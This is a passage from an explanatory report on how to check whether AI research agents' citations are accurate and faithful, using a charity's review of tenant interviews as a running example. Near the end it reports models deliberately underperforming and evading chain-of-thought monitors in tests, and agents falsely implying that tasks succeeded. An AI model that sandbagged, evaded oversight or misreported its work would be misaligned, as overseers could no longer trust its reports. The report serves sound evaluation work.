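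During training, a verifier checked that each record had the right format, named a tool call that had happened, contained authentic evidence, and had a fitting label. If any record failed, the whole answer earned no reward, even if it was correct. The final model scored 93.6% on traceability, up from 77.5% before this reward-based stage. It also answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without such records.

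The method is expensive because it requires training a model, which a charity that buys access to a commercial one cannot do. Yu and colleagues also tested it on questions about images, with example answers that average 2.4 sentences, so its value for an eight-page report is unknown. One part of the reward would even do harm in a folder review:

citation efficiency = tool calls cited in the answer / all tool calls made

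When a question is about one photograph, this penalty discourages pointless tool calls. But an agent searching forty interview transcripts for mentions of repairs would lose reward for opening any that had none, even though the researcher wants it to open every one.

### Selecting passages first

An agent can copy out the relevant passages, each with its file name and line numbers, and write the report from them. Before the agent starts writing, software can confirm that every passage appears word for word in the cited file.

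Hirsch and colleagues tried a version of this on AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. In AI-Q, several researcher agents write notes with citations, and a main agent turns the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the cited pages. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision, which measures whether the citations given were good ones, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The reports' quality score hardly changed. The gain in supported claims could be due to chance, because the standard errors on that measure are about four points. The gain in precision is somewhat more convincing.

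With this method, passages from forty interviews can take up more of the agent's context than notes on them would. The method also works badly for some claims. No passage can support "none of the tenants mentioned asbestos", which depends on a search of all forty transcripts, so the link should lead to the search log and the list of files searched.

### Matching sources after writing

In the third approach, software adds the sources after the agent has written its report, so the agent itself doesn't change. For each claim, the software ranks the available passages by how well they match and attaches the best one. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several ranking methods on 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passage. BM25, a long-established formula that ranks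 texts by the words they share, put the right passage first 69% of the time. The best language model did so 76% of the time and the worst 51%, while a random choice would have been right 3% of the time.

BM25 runs on an ordinary computer and costs almost nothing, but it often misses the right passage when the claim and the passage use different words. On the quarter of questions with the least shared vocabulary, it found the right passage 31% of the time, compared with 53% for the better model. BM25 also cannot tell support from contradiction. "The council repaired the boiler" and "the council never repaired the boiler" share nearly every word, so each match needs a separate check.

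Matching cannot find support for a claim that has none. Goo and colleagues found that when a citation really did not support its claim, usually none of the other passages did either. If the software searches the whole folder, it may also link a sentence to transcript 33, which the agent never opened. Even if the transcript supports the sentence, the link would wrongly suggest that the agent had used it. The harness should limit the search to text that reached the model, or label any link it added afterwards.

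For the tenants' report, selecting passages first seems the best default, because the software can check the passages before they reach the report. Matching afterwards helps to find a better passage when a link fails.

### Counting accurate and missing citations

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize the links between statements and sources in two numbers, which they calculate from a pair of grids. In both grids, each row is a statement and each column is a source. A cell in the citation grid contains 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support grid contains 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it.

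citation accuracy = cells with 1 in both grids / cells with 1 in the citation grid

citation thoroughness = cells with 1 in both grids / cells with 1 in the support grid

Their worked example has seven statements and five sources:

| Statement | Sources it cites | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | None |
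| 7 | None | None |

Four of the answer's seven citations are right, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid contains ten 1s because, for example, source 4 also supports statement 1 and source 5 supports statement 2. The answer cites four of these ten, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

Statements 3 and 6 both cite sources that don't support them. None of the five sources supports statement 3, so the writer should remove it or look for new evidence. Another source on the list supports statement 6, so the writer only needs to change the citation.

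An agent can raise its accuracy or thoroughness score without improving the answer. If it cited all five sources after all seven statements, thoroughness would be 100%, but accuracy would fall to 10/35, or 29%. If it deleted its three bad citations, accuracy would be 100% and thoroughness would stay at 40%, but statement 3 would still be unsupported. Low thoroughness is not necessarily a fault, since a reader rarely needs three sources for the same fact.

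A buyer should therefore also ask what share of all claims has support, including those without a citation. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in one set of reports from OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent, the cited sources supported 63.6% of the cited claims but 28.8% of all claims.

### What audits of citations found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research products and reported results as of 27 August 2025. They had to collect the answers with browser scripts because the products' APIs did not return everything the audit needed, including the answer text, citations and web addresses. Anyone who wants to audit a product regularly should check what its API returns before buying it.

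Among the deep research modes, GPT-5 had the most accurate citations, at 79.1%, followed by You.com at 72.3%. Perplexity's citations were 58.0% accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any of its listed sources. These two results are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the audit classed as irrelevant. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Because of these discrepancies, and because the products have changed since, the audit's method is more useful than its ranking.

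A citation can also fail because its source does not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 50,000 web addresses from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% did not work. They classed a non-working address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it, and 3% to 13% met this test. They regard these rates as lower bounds, although a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

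Dead links are the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-checking tool, and the share of dead links, which had been between 4.9% and 16.0%, fell below 1%. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected. For the tenants' report, matching the citations to the manifest already makes this check with certainty.

Existence says little about support. Jeong had three open-weight models research unanswered biomedical questions with ten search tools, then looked at the 4,863 citations they produced. Only about 0.7% were invented. A model read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim:

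| Verdict | Share of 4,649 real citations |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 37.4% |
| Partly supports it | 46.7% |
| Does not support it | 15.9% |

Some citations in the large middle group may be sound, since a paper's full text can support a detail that its abstract leaves out. But when the judge had the full text of 149 sources, it still rejected 16.1% of them. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected only 10.6% of the real citations when it judged them by title and abstract, and a few non-experts who checked a sample also flagged fewer than the first judge did. No medical experts have judged the citations yet, so the true failure rate remains uncertain.

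Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in them existed, but about 74% did not support the claims they were cited for. An organisation that tests its agent against model-written answers could therefore mark correct citations as wrong.

When an agent takes numbers from the user's own files, its most common mistake may be using a real number in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen research problems, with all working files released. They labelled 256 numbers from the papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. The files supported 158 of the other 211. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere in the files. After correcting for how they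 had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced.

In one case, a paper reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an average error. In another, 1.57 was given as a measure of extra computation but matched only a line recording how many seconds a step took. The charity's agent could similarly give the waiting time for a boiler as the waiting time for a window. A search for "eleven weeks" would find the words and seem to confirm the claim.

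### Where the mistakes enter

A wrong link in the final report may come from the agent that wrote the report or from a subagent that passed on bad notes. Hirsch and colleagues separate these cases by checking each agent only against what it received. They take a sentence the agent wrote, find the parts of its input that support it, and compare the citations. The sentence can fail in four ways:

- Hallucination: the agent's input does not support the sentence.
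- Uncited input reliance: the sentence depends on a part of the input that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some citations but left out ones that the sentence needs.

If the sentence passes, the researchers move back to the agent that supplied the input and repeat the test, until they find an error or reach an original document. They tested this method on three open-source systems, with 20 questions for each. A model judged whether sentences passed, and on 50 sentences its verdict matched the human one 76% of the time.

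In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. Yet when Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. This is partly because some of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. The tracing method probably contributes too, because it works backward from the report and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher agent invented a waiting time and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

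The agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In AI-Q, where a single summary covered all the documents from a search, the rate was 62.0%. This suggests giving each subagent one transcript at a time and keeping the results separate, although the systems also used different models, which may explain some of the difference. The source identifiers also need to be passed on with the results. The second system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which a reader who had only the sources could not look up.

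Revising a finished report can also leave more of its cited claims unsupported. Chen and colleagues asked five research agents to revise their reports and, for the four that produced citations, measured the share of cited claims that had support before and after. When the request was only to change the format, such as by adding bullet points, the share for OpenAI's agent fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. Perplexity's agent did worst when asked simply to reflect on its report and revise it. On one set of questions, its share fell from 71.7% to 16.1%. The share for DR Tulu, an open model trained for this kind of report, changed by only a few points.

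The agents made more than 90% of the specific changes the feedback asked for, so a user who looked only at those changes would have been satisfied. If the researcher asks for a shorter version, the harness should compare each claim's old and new links and rerun the whole check.

### How far to trust an automatic checker

Nobody at the charity will check hundreds of links by hand after every revision, so a model has to do most of the checking. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on answers agents had written from scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mostly on the checker.

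The same checkers were tested on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The most lenient accepted 90% of the good citations but caught only 54% of the bad ones. The strictest caught 97% of the bad ones but accepted only 25% of the good ones, so much of a high failure rate can come from a strict checker rejecting good citations. Checkers also disagree about individual citations. Among three of them, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A supplier's reported failure rate of 3% is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier names the checker.

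Goo and colleagues propose to control the errors by setting the threshold on known examples. The checker gives every citation a score between 0 and 1, where a low score suggests that the source does not support the claim. They collect *n* citations that they know are bad, sort them by score from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position *k*:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

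Here α is the share of bad citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 known bad citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90, so the threshold is the ninetieth score. The software flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. If a new bad citation comes from the same population as the 99, the chance of catching it is at least 90%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Goo and colleagues first created bad examples by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. They then tested claims that human annotators had judged unsupported, where the passage was on the right topic but did not establish the claim. These averaged 0.50. The threshold set to catch 90% of the easy errors caught only 37% of the harder ones, and a threshold set to catch 98% of the easy errors caught only 61% of the harder ones.

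Setting the threshold on harder examples restores the guarantee, but the software then flags more correct citations for someone to review. If the charity tests its checker by linking claims to random answers, the checker will seem more accurate than it is. The charity should test it on the errors that worry staff, such as the right tenant but the wrong repair, or "three weeks" where the report says "three months".

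A simpler program can complement the model when checking numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that searches the agent's result files for the reported value and scores the match by how many words appear near the value in both the report and the file. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its score is high enough and exceeds the scores of all ten altered values. This comparison guards against coincidental matches, since almost any value will match something in files full of similar numbers.

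| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as checker | About 95% | 19 |

Searching for the value alone is nearly useless, since it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The program is strict and misses about half of the supported numbers, while the model finds nearly all of them but also accepts more than a third of the unsupported ones. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune any method, 52 passed both the program and the model, and 51 of those were supported. The charity could accept numbers that pass both and have a person check the rest. It should not treat the rest as false, because most of the numbers that the program did not certify were supported.

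### When the citation is right

A link can pass every check even when the source is wrong. A tenant may misremember how long she waited, and the report will repeat her mistake even if it cites her correctly. Goo and colleagues confirmed that their checker does not test whether the source is right. On 843 medical questions, its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the study's conclusion was yes or no.

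A report can also be misleading even when every link is accurate. Suppose the agent read 26 tenant interviews, 11 describing waits of more than three months and 15 describing shorter ones. If the report cites only the 11, each after a true sentence about that tenant, its citation accuracy is 100%. The researcher would discover the other 15 only from the list of transcripts that the agent read but did not cite.

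A passage that supports a claim didn't necessarily influence it, because the agent may have settled on "long waits" first and looked for a suitable passage afterwards. Finding out requires a test, such as rerunning the agent without the passage.

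## Testing whether a citation or stated reason is faithful

Suppose the tenants' report contains the sentence "The boiler in Block C was out for eleven weeks [12]." The charity researcher can ask three separate questions about it:

| Question | How to answer it | What "yes" would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Did the logged event happen? | Compare the harness's log with an independent record | The agent did receive the passage from transcript 12 |
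| Does the source support the claim? | Read the passage next to the sentence | The tenant says the boiler was out for eleven weeks |
| Did the source influence the claim? | Remove or change the source and see whether the claim changes | Without transcript 12, the agent would have been less likely to write the sentence |

An agent can cite a passage that it received and that supports its sentence, even if it didn't use that passage to write the sentence. For example, it may have taken a figure from a neighbour's interview and afterwards picked a supporting passage in transcript 12 as the citation.

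### Knowing the answer before finding the source

A language model can name the capital of Germany from its training, without reading anything. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this question to explain how a correct citation can mislead. The model has two documents in its context window, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful, but the output may be identical. A reader would notice a problem only if the model cited the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

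Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document was among those the model received.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Audits of citation accuracy test the second condition but rarely the third. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) separate corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which cause the model to write it, using terms they credit to research from 2023. Wallat and colleagues applied this distinction to citations that a model writes itself, and designed an experiment that later work on citation faithfulness has built on.

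The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real questions that Wikipedia pages can answer. They gave the model five passages for each question. After it answered, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives the model no good reason to cite that document. If the model cited it anyway, the researchers took this as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model had chosen its answer first and then looked for matching words.

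| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The second answer repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the reported percentages cover only those cases. Wallat and colleagues also had to assume that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer, which they could not check without examining the model's internal states.

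*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) overstates the result by presenting 57% as the upper limit for post-rationalised citations in current systems generally. The figure is the highest of three rates for a single model, in an experiment designed to provoke the behaviour.

### The reproduction with a control

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered documents without the added phrase. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with this control and subtracted one rate from the other:

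attributable rate = share citing the document with the added words − share citing it without them

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by adding four consecutive words from its own answer to a passage in its context. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

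The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. With the words added, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the words, it cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. The 79% to 90% rate alone therefore doesn't show widespread unfaithfulness. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim they were testing, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, but three of the four samples were small.

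For their main measure, they added the words to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate here is zero by design. Taking the words out restores the original context, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it reproduced its original answer. The table gives the share of claims for which the citation moved to the altered passage, for the base model and for three search agents that other teams had trained from it:

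| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for the base model as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. This fits two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI was about one in eleven. They cannot explain why the rate was so much lower on RAGTruth, and they warn against treating a rate from one set of texts as a property of the model.

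These figures measure how often a citation moves when matching words appear elsewhere. The share of everyday citations that are unfaithful could be higher, because a model that knows Germany's capital may cite the correct document and keep citing it after the change, and this test would miss the rationalisation. The share could also be lower, because a citation that moves may still be faithful. The prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and the altered passage did contain the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

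The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, but this did not make their citations measurably more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any question set. R-Search had higher rates on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also switched off the agents' own searching so that every model had the same five passages, and the training may affect citations only when an agent searches for itself.

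The result was probably null because the reward did not depend on the citations. An agent that gave the right answer but cited the wrong passage still received the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding words to an uncited passage during training and penalising the model if it then cites that passage, but they have not tried this.

The model's training cannot supply facts such as how long the boiler in Block C was out, so the model has to get them from the tenants' interviews or make them up. General statements are more vulnerable to post-hoc rationalisation. A model may produce the claim that tenants complain about damp and slow repairs before reading any interviews, and forty interviews will almost certainly contain a passage it can cite in support.

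### Removing one source at a time

The most direct test of influence is to take a source away and measure how much less likely the claim becomes:

effect(s) = log p(claim | all sources) − log p(claim | all sources except s)

Here p is the probability that the model would write exactly this claim, given the question, the sources and the part of the report before it. To compute p, software gives the model the existing text and reads off the probability of each word, so the model does not have to write a new report. An effect of zero means removing the source made no difference, and 0.69 means it halved the probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by at least a factor of two.

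*The Deterministic Horizon* defines the same test as the plain difference between the two probabilities. Logarithms are more practical for long claims, because the exact wording of a twenty-word sentence may have a probability of one in a billion. The plain difference would then be close to zero even for a source that mattered a great deal.

A removal test can also find the origin of a mistake. Suppose the model misreads "three weeks" in transcript 7 and writes in the report that a tenant waited three months. Someone searching for a passage that supports the claim will find none, but a removal test can identify transcript 7 because the model would have been less likely to write the claim without it.

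The test can fail when two sources contain the same information. Suppose transcripts 12 and 19 come from neighbours in Block C who share the boiler, and both tenants say it was out for eleven weeks. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

| Transcripts available | Probability of the claim | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All forty | 0.80 | – |
| All except 12 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
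| All except 19 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| All except 12 and 19 | 0.02 | 3.69 |

If the researcher removed one transcript at a time, she would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both reduces the probability to a fortieth of its original value. A low score for one transcript therefore does not show that the agent ignored it. Interview transcripts often overlap in this way because many people describe the same problems. Testing every pair among forty transcripts would take 780 removals, and testing every combination would take about a trillion.

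### Removing sources at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, needs far fewer removals. It has three steps:

1. Software removes a random selection of sources, with each source equally likely to stay or go, and computes the probability of the existing claim. It repeats this with new random selections.
2. It converts each probability p into log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a simple formula.
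3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this value from the sources that were present. Each source has a weight in the formula, and that weight is its score.

The fitting method, called LASSO, favours formulas in which most weights are zero. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), this helps because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text, so the software can find a good formula with fewer removals than there are sources. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context had 98 sentences and the software needed only 32 random removals, compared with 98 if it had tested each sentence separately.

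Random removal also helps with the neighbours' transcripts, because both will be missing from about a quarter of the selections. If we fit the linear formula to the four invented probabilities, counting each equally and leaving out the LASSO penalty, transcripts 12 and 19 get weights of about 2.6 and 2.7, which makes it clear that both matter.

The size of the predicted effects is still wrong. A linear formula adds up the contributions of the sources, so it cannot represent two transcripts that can substitute for each other. It predicts that removing one of them would reduce the probability from 0.93 to about 0.5, but the probability barely changes. One of the checks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would not reveal this error, because it compares the predicted and actual order of the results, from most to least probable, and the order here is correct. The researcher could use the scores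 to identify the transcripts that matter, then remove them together to confirm that they do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with tasks such as answering a question from a Wikipedia article or summarising a news story. All the sources were in the context window at once, and ContextCite could read the model's word probabilities. Neither condition necessarily holds for a commercial agent that works through a folder.

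### Testing a whole agent

The agent makes many model calls to produce the tenants' report. The researcher could apply a removal test to just the last call, in which the agent writes the report, or to the whole run.

Testing the last call takes little work if the harness has stored the text that the model received. Software can delete transcript 12 from that text and recompute the probability of the claim. But this misses any influence the transcript had earlier. If context compaction has replaced the transcript with a summary, or a subagent has passed on only its notes, there is no transcript to delete, and the summary or notes still contain "eleven weeks". The test also leaves the earlier part of the report in place. If the introduction already mentions eleven weeks, a later sentence with the same figure will remain probable whichever transcript the software deletes.

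To capture earlier influence, the researcher would have to take transcript 12 out of the folder and run the agent again from the start. At twenty minutes a run, doing this once for each of the forty transcripts would take more than 13 hours. The new runs would also diverge from the original. Without transcript 12, the agent might open other files, divide the work differently and write a report that does not mention Block C, leaving her no matching sentence to compare.

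Some of these differences would appear even if she removed nothing, because an agent can make different choices each time. So she needs a control here too, and can get one by running the agent several times on the unchanged folder. If the eleven-week figure appears in nine of ten reports from the full folder but in only one of ten without transcripts 12 and 19, she has good evidence that those transcripts influenced it. Ten runs for each of the forty removals, plus ten for the full folder, would be 410 runs and take about 137 hours.

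Testing only the few claims on which a decision depends makes more sense. For the boiler, the researcher could remove both transcripts together and compare ten runs with ten unchanged ones, which would take under seven hours, or less if run in parallel. She could also change "eleven weeks" to "five weeks" in copies of both transcripts and see whether the report changes with them. Wallat and colleagues similarly propose that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or fall back on other evidence. Altering a detail may also disturb the rest of the run less than removing whole interviews.

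### Comparing citations with influence

Once the researcher has estimates of influence, she can compare them with the report's citations. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, sort the documents a model received into four groups. The table shows their labels, with invented numbers for the run in which the agent read 30 transcripts at least in part and cited 14:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes little |
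|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | "Used": 11 transcripts | "Hallucinated citation": 3 transcripts |
| **Not cited** | "Uncited influential": 4 transcripts | "Low influence": 12 transcripts |

The agent relied on the four influential transcripts without citing them. One of them might be the first interview, from which the agent took its four themes. This reliance may be harmless, but the researcher should know about it.

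To find material that the agent read and then ignored, she should look in the 12 uncited transcripts that had little influence. Some may have contained nothing relevant, and others may have repeated what the agent already had. The text of the 10 transcripts that never reached the model cannot have influenced the report. Those transcripts are not in the table, so she needs the manifest to find them.

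The three cited transcripts with little influence may be post-hoc citations, but "hallucinated citation" is too harsh a name for this group. If the report cited both neighbours about the boiler and the researcher removed one interview at a time, each would seem to have little influence because the other would still support the claim. Both would then be in this group, even though the citations were correct and the agent had relied on them.

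The table also leaves out influences other than the supplied documents, such as the model's training. To test for these, the researcher can remove all forty transcripts at once, along with any notes made from them, from the model's input. If a claim about damp remains almost as probable, the model did not need the interviews to write it.

Faizan and Alharthi's table is useful, but they give little evidence of how often each of its cells occurs. They ran their system on 7,405 questions but turned off the influence test, because removing each of ten documents in turn would have required about 11 model calls per question. The influence results they discuss come from a single example, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had to decide whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. The influence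 test labelled one of these as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also labelled seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

These labels deserve little weight. The software could not read the model's word probabilities, so Faizan and Alharthi measured visible changes instead:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of cited documents

Both changes range from 0 to 1. The threshold for "influential" is usually the median score for that question, so a document can fall below it and still have a high score. The mean score in the example was 0.97. If that is the mean over the ten documents, none of them can have scored much below 0.65, so removing even the supposedly hallucinated citation must have changed much of the answer's wording. The small model may have rephrased its answer after any change to its context. Faizan and Alharthi could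 have tested this by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents, and measuring how much the wording changed.

The score can also miss real influence. Removing a document might lower the probability of the model's preferred next word from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer, because the model would still choose that word. Faizan and Alharthi therefore warn that a "low influence" label does not prove a document had no effect.

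### What stated reasons are worth

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the log includes this text, it may contain an explanation such as "Transcripts 20 to 40 repeat the same complaints, so I will focus on the first half." Whether to believe the explanation again depends on whether it influenced the answer. Researchers test this in a similar way, by changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

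*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues as evidence that models' answers could depend on misleading cues, and that changing the written reasoning often had little effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues summarize another 2023 study, by Lanham and colleagues, as finding that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and produced it after the fact in others. In 2025, Barez and colleagues extended the concern to agents, whose stated plans and reasons for using a tool may not determine what they do. Newer models have replaced the ones in the 2023 experiments, so those results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is now.

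An agent's reasoning also differs from a chatbot's because the agent may act on it later. Yuan and colleagues point out that an unsupported belief can enter an agent's memory and affect one decision after another. If the tenants' agent writes that transcripts 20 to 40 are repetitive, it may skip them for that reason, even if the statement was a guess. The researcher can check such a statement in the log, which shows whether the agent had opened any of those files when it wrote the sentence. Yuan and colleagues turn this kind of check into a score:

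unfaithfulness = reasoning steps without enough support / all reasoning steps

A step counts as supported if it follows from the task, the earlier steps and the evidence available at the time. Despite its name, this score measures support, so a chain of thought could receive a perfect score without having influenced the answer.

Recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, then reported that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader or another system is less able to detect misconduct from the reasoning it writes. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI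 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. None of the reported findings concerns whether a model gives its real reason for leaving out a document. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without depending on the chain of thought, and the same conclusion should apply to logs for document reviews. A log can store the agent's reasons as leads to follow up, but a stated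 reason should not count as proof that the agent read or relied on a file.

### Reading the model's internal states

One alternative is to examine a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used them to detect false reports of completed work. Of the 3,210 runs they collected from three open models, 940 ended in a report that falsely implied success. Many of the tasks came from Guo and colleagues' tests with disabled file readers and missing documents.

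Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to estimate from a model's internal states whether its report would be false. At each step of a run, the software saved the model's internal state at the last token of its input. It then combined the state from the first step, which reflects the original task, a weighted average of the states from up to three recent steps, and the state just before the model wrote its report.

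On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models. The best language model judging the same runs from the text scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The probe also gave higher risk scores to runs with false reports before the agent had written them, which leaves time to intervene. When the risk score passed a threshold, the software prompted the agent to review what it had actually done.

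| Model and prompt | False reports without MCAIR | False reports with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Across all prompts, the rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Human annotators judged the reports, so the improvement does not depend on the probe's scores. But the rates exclude incomplete outputs, so if the intervention caused more of those, the measured drop would overstate its benefit.

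Part of the probe's success may also come from detecting that a tool had failed. Every false report in the data came from a task with a built-in obstacle, while many accurate reports came from tasks without one. A probe that detected only the obstacle would therefore perform better than chance. OverclaimBench would be a harder test, because all its files are readable and the agent stops early.

MCAIR does not test whether a particular source influenced a claim. Xu and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches what the agent did, Yuan and colleagues apply the word to reasoning that the evidence supports, and Wallat and colleagues also require that the source influenced the claim. A supplier that advertises a "faithfulness" score should specify which of these it measured. The charity could not run MCAIR itself on a commercial model, because the method needs access to the model's internal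 states, which usually only the developer has. Xu and colleagues tested three models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the method works as well on the much larger models behind commercial agents.

### Whether a citation added afterwards is good enough

The researcher may not need to test influence for a claim about a single tenant or repair. If transcript 12 supports the sentence about the boiler, she can confirm it in a minute, and it makes little difference whether the agent read the passage before writing the sentence or found it afterward. A lawyer, too, may remember a rule and look up the case only when writing the footnote. A correct citation gives the reader what she needs for such a claim, and rerunning the agent to test influence would waste money.

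Wallat and colleagues object that checking is harder in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may not be able to judge a passage on their own. Readers may then trust an answer because it appears to come from the cited source, although the model produced it from memory. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "source", but readers would need an expert even if the citation were faithful, because a model can rely on a medical study and still misunderstand it.

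It is a more serious mistake to treat citations as evidence of how the agent used the material. An agent could write a plausible report on tenants' complaints from general knowledge, and matching software could then search the interview transcripts and find a supporting passage for nearly every sentence. The report might cite thirty transcripts accurately even though none of them affected its content. If the interviews contained something unexpected, such as a contractor who demanded cash, the report would probably omit it. Checking the citations would not reveal the omission, because the sentences in the report would still have support.

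For this reason, links added afterwards need their own label, and the number of cited transcripts should never appear under the heading "used".

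## Showing the trace to people who must check it

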